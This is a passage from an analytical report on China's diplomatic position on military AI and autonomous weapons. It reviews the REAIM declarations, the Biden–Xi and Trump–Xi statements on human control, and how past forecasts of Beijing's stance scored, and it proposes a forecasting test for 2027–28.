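| Hawk-like defending drones | Simulated | Whether the PLA will adopt them |
| Drones that recognise and track targets | Requested in tenders | Whether suppliers delivered them |
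| Blowfish armed helicopter drone | Advertised for export | Whether anyone uses it without an operator |

Nothing here contradicts China's declared position, mainly because the position is so loose. The table does rule out the strictest reading of that position, in which a person approves every attack.

### Four declarations and one signature

It is easier to verify whether China signed a declaration than how the software in its weapons is set. Since 2023, governments have drawn up four non-binding international declarations on responsible military AI. Three came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started, and the United States led the fourth.

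Three weeks after the third REAIM summit, RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted more than 50 countries supporting the first summit's document, more than 60 supporting the second's and 40 supporting the third's. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 for the third.

| Declaration | What its supporters called for | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Human oversight and national frameworks for military AI | Endorsed |
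| US-led political declaration, February 2023, revised that November | Legal reviews, testing, training, and ways to deactivate a system | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Similar measures in more detail, and human control in decisions on nuclear use | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Risk assessments, audit trails and exchanges of information on national policies | Did not endorse |

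China has endorsed only the first of the four documents. Based on that record alone, a forecaster would expect it to refuse the next one, but four cases are few, and most countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña did not sign either. According to Geopolitechs, 85 countries attended and 35 signed at the time. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The United States, which had supported both earlier REAIM documents, also did not sign.

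The content of the 2026 document makes China's refusal to endorse it harder to explain. In REAIM (2026), the governments "invite" states to follow its recommendations, and they soften many of these further with "consider" or "encourage". They say software that advises commanders "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which is nearly the same wording a PLA Daily writer used on New Year's Eve 2024. The document never uses the phrase "human control", only "human judgement" and a degree of "human involvement" that suits the context. China's position that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control is stricter on this point.

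Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. According to the ministry, Li told the summit that countries should abandon the pursuit of absolute military advantage and that the UN should play its due role. Li also said that China would keep developing military AI, avoid an arms race and maintain "policy transparency". The ministry's account does not explain why China did not sign.

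Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang did offer reasons. Jin wrote that principles such as "responsible use" are vague, that the declaration does nothing to offset the lead of countries that started early, and that it could entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China is catching up and needs room to research and deploy military AI independently. According to Jin, both China and the United States thought the text too general to deal with concrete risks such as autonomous weapons.

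These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a text can't easily be both too vague to matter and strict enough to hold China back. China's own principles are also no more precise. Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the capital's Party committee, and a reporter's signed article there doesn't bind the foreign ministry. Still, the remark about needing room to deploy is unusually frank, and the public record contains no better explanation.

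Beijing might also have disliked some of the document's requests. Its supporters encourage states to share information about national policies, oversight and legal reviews of weapons, and to explore visits to each other's facilities. They make exceptions for national security, so China could have signed and shared nothing, but other governments could then have asked why. The United States has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, while China has published no equivalent, despite Li's promise of transparency.

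### Refusing the sponsor or the text

China most likely stayed out of the US-led declaration because the United States wrote it. Jin accuses Washington of making rules in a "small circle" of allies, and China endorsed the Dutch-led Call to Action in the same month that the United States launched its declaration.

Sponsorship is a weaker explanation for why China didn't sign at Seoul and A Coruña. The Netherlands, whose text China had accepted 19 months earlier, co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. Spain led the third summit and the United States didn't sign, so Beijing could hardly dismiss the result as an American project. The REAIM organisers also took some care not to compete with the UN. In the 2026 text, they acknowledge the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and the GGE's work, and describe REAIM as complementing such efforts. Pakistan, a close partner of China and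 a major buyer of its weapons, is on Spain's list.

Between 2023 and 2026, the summit documents changed mostly in their level of detail. China signed the Call to Action, which was general, but not the Seoul document, which recommended specific measures, or the A Coruña document, which was about putting principles into practice. This record fits a government that accepts broad principles but avoids commitments that others could check. It also fits one that grew less willing to let middle powers lead on the subject. Zhou Bo, the retired senior colonel, spoke only for himself at Tsinghua when he urged China and the United States to lead, but the record would look the same if Beijing shared his preference.

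According to Yang, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, argued at the same Tsinghua event that countries broadly accept three principles: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command. If Geiss is right, a country's signature on any of these principles reveals little about that country. Geiss nevertheless considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now.

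### Nuclear weapons, September and November 2024

The Seoul summit is an unusually good test of whether China refuses texts because of their content. The summit's Blueprint for Action called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi accepted a similar principle when he met President Biden in Lima.

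According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. China's state broadcaster gave almost the same account in October 2026. CCTV News' *A "Turning Point" for China and the US on AI?* (translated) reported that the two heads of state confirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military uses of AI with a prudent and responsible attitude.

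The broadcaster's version is a summary from two years later, so it matters little that it leaves out the careful consideration of risks. It matters more that, in both accounts, the two leaders jointly affirm the principle and apply it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV also repeated the commitment under a different American president, which suggests that Beijing still regards it as its own.

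One explanation for the change between September and November is that China was dealing with a different partner. In an agreement with Washington alone, China appears as one of two great powers, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of more than 60 signatories. Another explanation is the wording. The Seoul clause covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, which could include software that analyses warnings of an attack, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted AI in its early-warning system could accept the Lima sentence and refuse the Seoul clause. Both explanations could be true, and the record isn't enough to distinguish between them.

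The Lima statement was a real diplomatic step, since China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. But China gave up little by agreeing to it, because it already requires an order from the Central Military Commission for any nuclear launch. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the statement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start". Commanders also have much stronger reasons to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons than of a small munition that hunts radars, so an analyst shouldn't assume the commitment extends to such munitions.

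### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne carries Bessent's words, which contain three different commitments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

| Bessent's words | Would they cover one loitering munition that picks its own radar? |
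| --- | --- |
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Yes, though "involved" could mean setting the target type before launch |
| "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Probably not, since one munition is hardly a major action |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | No |

The last two versions are much narrower than the first, because they require a person to take part in starting a campaign but leave open everything the weapons do afterwards. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, and an analyst who relies on the word "any" would be using the least careful part of the interview.

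Journalists then strengthened the claim further. The summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar article says humans must stay "in the loop" on major military AI decisions, and the headline describes them as "in charge". Bessent never said that a person would approve each attack. Someone who read only the summary would think Xi had made a much stricter promise than anyone had reported.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the day of the talks, gives China's account. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence follows one on counternarcotics, illegal immigration and fraud, and precedes one on Taiwan. It does not mention weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua's summary of Trump's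 remarks leaves out AI.

Xinhua presents human control as something Xi said, but reports elsewhere in the same text that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a relationship of strategic stability. Chinese officials do use "agreed" when discussing AI. After Trump's visit in May, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV reported that the two sides agreed at the September summit in Washington to hold that dialogue, with a next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Leaving the word out of the Shenzhen passage on human control therefore looks deliberate, although a short summary written within hours can also omit things by accident.

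| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American account | Written White House statement | Treasury secretary on television |
| What it covers | Decision to use nuclear weapons, prudence with military AI | Military decisions that AI makes |
| Who holds the view in the Chinese account | Both leaders | Xi |
| What the Chinese account covers | The same as the American one | AI in general |

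Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration, which could naturally have included a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) summarises it as a vow that nuclear war must never be fought, a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, UN reform and more fuel. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a sarcastic commentary for Newsweek, also lists a complaint about international courts. Neither article lists AI among the declaration's contents.

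Xi's phrase was also old. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi called at the White House on 24 September for AI to stay "under human control". The Party's theoretical journal used the phrase in November about AI as a whole. It was a standard Chinese line that Trump may have accepted, though an analyst who had seen only the Shenzhen readout might have taken it for a concession to Trump.

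Most likely, Xi repeated the line, the two men talked about armed forces in general terms, and Bessent reported the American understanding of that conversation. Xi may have said something more specific about "major" military actions that Beijing preferred not to publish. Beijing's own principles already include human control of weapons, so it would have little reason to contradict Bessent in either case, and its silence does not confirm his account.

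A recent example gives reason to treat American accounts of agreement with care. After the September summit, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen talks still used "artificial intelligence". CCTV had described the new name as one that Trump ordered the US government to adopt. Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the new term, but either way the American account did not predict Chinese official usage.

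Chinese audiences may also understand human control as a demand on the United States. CCTV's October programme used only American examples to illustrate the dangers of military AI. In one, taken from a CNN report, an AI tool led US forces to mistake a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, and they prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the intelligence. The example is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but Chinese viewers would learn nothing from it about how the PLA uses such tools.

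Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the Shenzhen understanding is firm, a Chinese text from the summit or the new dialogue should attribute it to both sides and apply it to weapons. Another Chinese statement attributing "AI always under human control" to Xi alone would add nothing to what Beijing had already said in September.

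## How earlier forecasts of Beijing's position turned out

Earlier forecasts can show how well people have read Chinese signals on military AI, provided that the forecasts were precise enough to check. Eleven from 2018 to 2026 were, some only barely. Each should be judged against the simple assumption that Beijing will keep saying and doing what it last said and did. That assumption was right in about eight of the eleven cases, and only three of the forecasts did better.

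### The ban with an asterisk

On 13 April 2018, China told the GGE that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and campaigners added it to their list of supporters the same day. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) lists 26 countries that wanted a ban and marks China with an asterisk because its call covered only use. The campaign's statement to the session, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), adds that China confirmed this limit when campaigners asked. Some later reports kept the qualifier, including PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, which described a partial ban that would not cover development.

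Readers could infer from the campaign's list that all 26 countries would vote for steps towards a treaty, though the campaign itself made no forecast. The first test was the First Committee's vote in November 2023. China abstained, and by the United Nations tally it was the only one of the 26 to abstain or vote against. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots called the abstention "a little disappointing", given China's earlier support for a legal instrument, but added that China disagreed with parts of the text on characteristics and definitions.

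In 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed China among the states calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, with an asterisk noting that China wanted to ban their use but not their development or production. The asterisk was the most informative part of the list. China had already backed a protocol on use in 2016, so someone who assumed its position had not changed would have done better than someone who thought it had.

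### Kania's doubts

Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was much more sceptical of the same announcement in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published four days after China made it. She noted that the Chinese air force had released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the same day as the announcement. She also compared China's five features with a 2011 PLA dictionary, which defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A loitering munition that used AI to choose which radar to attack would fit the dictionary's definition but not the one China gave the GGE.

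Kania concluded from these signals that the pledge was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons, and that the PLA would probably concentrate on keeping its weapons secure and controllable. Both conclusions can be checked, and the first has held up well. *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) described continued Chinese investment in robotics and swarms, and the drone tenders of 2025 and the swarm test of January 2026 followed. But China already had the Harpy, so assuming no change would have led to the same forecast.

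The second forecast was right about PLA Daily, whose writers kept asserting the commander's authority. It is not known whether units follow the same rule. Kania also thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, but that forecast can't be tested while China is at peace.

Kania also noted that the position paper China submitted in April 2018 left out the treaty China had supported in 2016, but that its delegation asked for one at the meeting within days. The omission was not a retreat, which is a good reason for caution about the treaty's absence from the 2025 white paper.

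### The pledge that came a year late

Four days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post exclusive, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. The sources said the presidents were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads.

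Biden announced a much smaller step, talks between experts from the two countries on the risks and safety of AI. The first official meeting took place on 14 May 2024.

Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) gives some rival predictions from before the summit. Matt Murray, a US ambassador, said he did not expect an agreement on AI. Joe Wang, a former American official, expected any deal to be "low-hanging fruit". He named nuclear command as the ideal candidate and thought conventional weapons would be murkier. The summit produced no AI agreement, as Murray expected. A year and a day later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the subject Wang had named. A prediction of "no change" could not have identified that subject, so Wang's forecast is the best of the eleven. It was also cautious and gave no date, and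 his reasoning depended more on what any government would want than on Chinese texts.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by Breaking Defense, said that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged. Taken as a forecast, this was right about the next two REAIM summits. For Seoul in 2024, it was also more accurate than predicting no change, since China had endorsed the previous REAIM document. His explanation has held up less well, because Xi accepted a "responsible" approach to military AI in Lima, and China listed "responsible use" among its own four principles in October 2026.

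### What forecasting platforms got right

Metaculus is a website where people forecast the probability of events and are scored for accuracy. Metaculus' *By 2024, will China clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize* (2021) asked whether China would state by the end of 2023 that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The 78 forecasters' final estimate was a 1 per cent chance, and the answer was no.

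The 1 per cent makes them look more certain than they were, because a question about to expire is easy. Metaculus's baseline score is a better guide:

score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0, and a certain forecast that proves right scores 100. The forecasters as a group scored 80.1. The site normally averages the score over the life of a question, so a steady forecast of about 13 per cent would have scored the same. Someone who said 1 per cent from the first day would have scored 98.6.

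A forecast of "no change" scored best again, but not because of better judgment. Xi's Lima statement came less than eleven months after the question closed. If he had made it before the question closed, a steady forecast of 1 per cent would have scored about −564 and one of 13 per cent about −195.

On a smaller Metaculus question, *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters also put the chance at 1 per cent and were right. In May 2026, traders on a prediction market bet on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China channel on AI safety by 22 May. The price of a "yes" share on such a market works as a rough probability, and Struct records prices between 38 and 65 cents, from seven traders who had staked $72 in all. The leaders did agree on an AI dialogue that month, and Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracked the market, later showed the price at 100 cents. A forecast of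 "no change" would have been wrong here, but the traders' prices were little better than a coin toss.

Other forecasts are still open. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked experienced Metaculus forecasters whether China would have built neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, according to public reports up to 2038. They gave it 15 per cent, against 20 per cent for the United States. One forecaster's reasoning shows how little that says about the systems themselves:

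| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it happens | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that the public finds out, if it does | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of a "yes" answer | 10.5% | 21% |

This forecaster thought China was more likely to use neural networks in this way but half as likely to be seen doing so. A "no" in 2038 would therefore be poor evidence that China had kept them out.

Definitions cause a different problem. A 2025 Metaculus question asked when a G20 country would first field lethal AI weapons that need no person in the loop, and the median estimate from 17 people was May 2031. But China, a G20 member, bought the Harpy in the 1990s, so by the broadest definition this had happened decades earlier. The forecasters must have meant a more capable weapon.

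### Mako's year of familiar themes

Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, made the clearest forecast of China's position on autonomous weapons. He predicted that Chinese delegates would "almost certainly reiterate familiar themes" all year and argue that conditions must mature before any binding commitment. He thought the GGE's draft would probably change only a little, with modest concessions on terminology about human judgement. He based this on China's record since 2022 and the absence of new working papers or rhetoric in early 2026.

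The autumn went largely as Mako expected. In October, Sun Xiaobo repeated China's call for human control to the First Committee, and the Review Conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate. Mako's forecast about maturing conditions is harder to confirm, because China Daily's summary of Sun's speech does not mention a treaty. Mako also predicted concessions on the text, but this can't be scored for Beijing because Mako did not say which governments would make them, and reports of the September session do not attribute any to China. The agreement that month on a description of LAWS, which Geo News calls a first step towards possible treaty talks, was arguably more than the small adjustments Mako predicted.

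Mako also suggested that the GGE might well highlight Beijing's growing power to shape arms discussions. That fits poorly with 2026, when, according to Løvold, Russia and the United States obtained the weak mandate they had sought and China hardly figured.

The main forecast was accurate and well argued, but it was a forecast of no change, so its accuracy can't show that close reading of Chinese texts improves on simply assuming no change. Mako's reading was more useful for explaining why Beijing was comfortable with its existing position.

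### The scores

| Forecast or inference | Main signal | What happened | Score | Was "no change" right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018: China, as a ban supporter, will vote for steps to a treaty | Speech in Geneva | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 | Wrong | Yes |
| 2018, Kania: China will build autonomous weapons anyway | Narrow definition, swarm contest | Tests and tenders continued | Right | Yes |
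| 2018, Kania: the PLA will stress control | Command culture | PLA Daily does; practice unknown | Partly right | Yes |
| 2021–23, Metaculus: no nuclear pledge by end of 2023 | Forecasters' judgement | None until November 2024 | Right | Yes |
| 2023, Patrick and colleagues: ban on AI in weapons at the summit | Two unnamed sources | Expert talks only | Wrong | Yes |
| 2023, Murray: no AI agreement at the summit | Official's own knowledge | Expert talks only | Right | Yes |
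| 2023, Wang: nuclear command is the likeliest deal | Shared interests | Lima statement, 2024 | Right | No |
| 2023, Zhao: China resists "responsible AI" texts | Past diplomacy | Refused in 2024 and 2026 | Right | Not in 2024 |
| Metaculus: no US–China AI treaty | Forecasters' judgement | None | Right | Yes |
| May 2026, market: about even odds of an AI channel | Traders' bets | Dialogue agreed | Little use | No |
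| 2026, Mako: familiar themes, no marked change | Record in the GGE | No marked change | Right | Yes |

Scoring the table took some judgement. Murray spoke of an "agreement", for example, and the two presidents did agree to hold talks.

### Where the errors came from

Much of the error in earlier forecasts came from careless retelling. Patrick and colleagues wrote that the presidents were poised to pledge a ban, which left some room for doubt. Digital Watch reported in *Biden and Xi to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that they "will announce a landmark deal". Careless retelling can also make Beijing look less willing to accept limits than it is. Fortune ran an AFP story about the Seoul summit under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), though the summit's declaration was non-binding and covered much else. A reader of the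 headline alone might have concluded that Beijing wanted to leave nuclear launches to AI, but two months later in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Readers also gave the November 2023 exclusive more authority than it had. Its claim came from unnamed sources, and a named American official was saying something different. Breaking Defense remarked that the South China Morning Post had become more supportive of Beijing, which might tempt an analyst to treat the paper's leaks as Chinese signals. This leak may have reflected a real Chinese proposal that Washington turned down, in which case it was a decent guide to what Beijing wanted, even though it poorly predicted the summit.

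General talk of AI is easily mistaken for weapons policy. After the same summit, Asia Times reported that the two countries had agreed to talks on AI in "sensitive military areas", although Biden had spoken only of AI's risks and safety. The May 2026 bet could be misread in the same way, because a correct forecast of an AI safety channel gives no information about what China allows its munitions to do.

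Some forecasts got the direction right but expected change too soon. The San Francisco story was right about nuclear weapons, but a year early. The closest its prediction about drones has come to being fulfilled is in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks three years later, which Beijing has not confirmed. Campaigners suggested in April 2018 that states could conclude a treaty by the end of 2019. Seven years after that date, the CCW's parties could not agree even on the word "negotiate".

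The hardest error to avoid is deciding beforehand whether Beijing is lying or sincere. Someone who assumed sincerity saw China on the list of 26 and expected it to vote accordingly. Someone who assumed deception could have cited the drone swarms as proof, but building them did not violate China's stated position, because it had asked only for a ban on use and had defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Kania avoided both extremes by describing an "apparent preference for optionality". The term "strategic ambiguity" still assumes that the vagueness is deliberate, whereas Nabila (2025), in *Ambiguitas sebagai Konstruksi Strategis*, an Indonesian thesis, attributes it to a contradiction between China's military interests and its image as a peaceful power that leads the Global South. All these explanations predict roughly the same votes, so the record can't show which is right.

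Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, recommend comparing what Beijing publishes for foreigners with what it publishes for its own people, and weighing its intentions as well as its capabilities. Their main example is the tariff war of 2025. Washington expected an export-dependent China to give way under 125 per cent tariffs, but China retaliated because its leaders could not risk looking weak at home. The advice is sensible, but analysts who follow it can still read what they want into both sets of texts.

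### Eleven forecasts are not a sample

These eleven cases can't give a success rate. They include only forecasts that were public and specific. People remember a dramatic failure like the San Francisco story better than a dull success, but many analysts must also have made confident private predictions that failed and went unrecorded. Four of the cases concern the same two events, the 2023 summit and the nuclear pledge that followed, so they are not independent. Hardly any of the eleven forecasts draw on the Party and military press, although that method most needs testing.

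### A test for 2027 and 2028

The CCW's next two years of talks make a good testing period. An organiser, such as a university or a forecasting platform, would publish the questions in January 2027 and collect probabilities before the first session. Eight questions would cover the main ways in which the Chinese position could move:

| Question | Deadline | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will China vote for the First Committee's main resolution on autonomous weapons? (asked each year) | End of 2027 and of 2028 | UN roll call |
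| Will China back a binding treaty at the UN without making it wait for conditions? | End of 2027 | Chinese text of the statement |
| Will China propose treaty language on LAWS in the CCW? | End of 2028 | Chinese working paper |
| Will China call for a ban on weapons with fewer than all five features? | End of 2028 | Chinese working paper |
| Will China endorse the next REAIM document? (void if there is no summit) | End of 2028 | Host government's list |
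| Will a Chinese official account say that both China and the United States promised human control of non-nuclear weapons? | End of 2027 | Foreign ministry or Xinhua text |
| Will China publish a rule on who may authorise an autonomous weapon's attack? | End of 2028 | Text from the defence ministry or Central Military Commission |
| Will the share of PLA Daily's AI articles that assert the commander's final authority fall below its 2018 level of 4.7 per cent? | Full year 2027 | A repeat of Lim's search |

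"No change" means answering no to all eight questions, which would probably be right for most of them, so forecasters should give probabilities. Suppose the rule gives every question a 10 per cent chance of change. Under the Metaculus formula, it scores about 85 when nothing changes and −232 when something does. An analyst who sees a signal and raises the chance to 40 per cent scores 26 or −32 instead. Compared with the rule, the analyst loses about 58 points if no change follows and gains 200 if one does. Raising the forecast improves the expected score if a change follows such signals more than about 23 per cent of the time, so an analyst can be useful even if no change follows three signals out of four.

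The organiser should also test whether the Chinese texts improve the forecasts. Every quarter, a random half of the forecasters would receive translated articles from the People's Daily and PLA Daily and new Chinese journal papers. The other half would receive only ordinary news and the record of past votes. If the first group did no better, the articles would be adding nothing beyond the news, a possibility that Wong's study of threats to Taiwan could not rule out.

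Eight questions are far too few to show whether the readers of Chinese texts forecast better than the other group. If the groups disagreed on one question in ten and the readers of Chinese texts were right in three-quarters of those cases, the organiser would need about 30 disagreements, and so about 300 questions, for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out luck. The General Assembly adopts more than 60 First Committee texts a year, so China's votes on them would supply about 120 questions in two years. Most of those votes will repeat the previous year's, though, so the groups will seldom disagree about them. The organiser could add questions on space weapons, cyber operations and landmines. Two years would probably be enough to reveal a large advantage but not a small one.

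The wording of a forecast question needs as much care as the numbers. Wehsener and colleagues say their forecasters debated at length whether the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops counted as a Chinese incursion, because nobody could establish from public information whether China had crossed the line of control. The organiser should therefore write out beforehand how borderline cases will be counted. For instance, an American official's account of what Xi said would not count as a Chinese statement, and neither would a press summary if the full text existed.

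The question in Struct's records has one useful rule, which is that expressions of openness and reports of negotiations did not count as an announcement. However, it relied mainly on the Trump administration to settle the answer, which makes it a poor test of China's position. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is a better model because it specifies the body, the kind of document, the commitment and the deadline. Its displayed chance of 25 per cent means little, as no one seems to have traded on it.

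For what China's forces may do, the organiser should ask for two probabilities, like those from the forecaster who gave 70 and 15 per cent. The first is the chance that, by the end of 2028, a Chinese unit will have standing permission to let a munition finish its attack after losing its communications link. The second is the chance that, if so, the public will learn of it by then. Only the product of the two, the chance that the permission both exists and is publicly known by the deadline, can be scored on time. The first probability should still be recorded, because a leaked order or a war could make it checkable years later.
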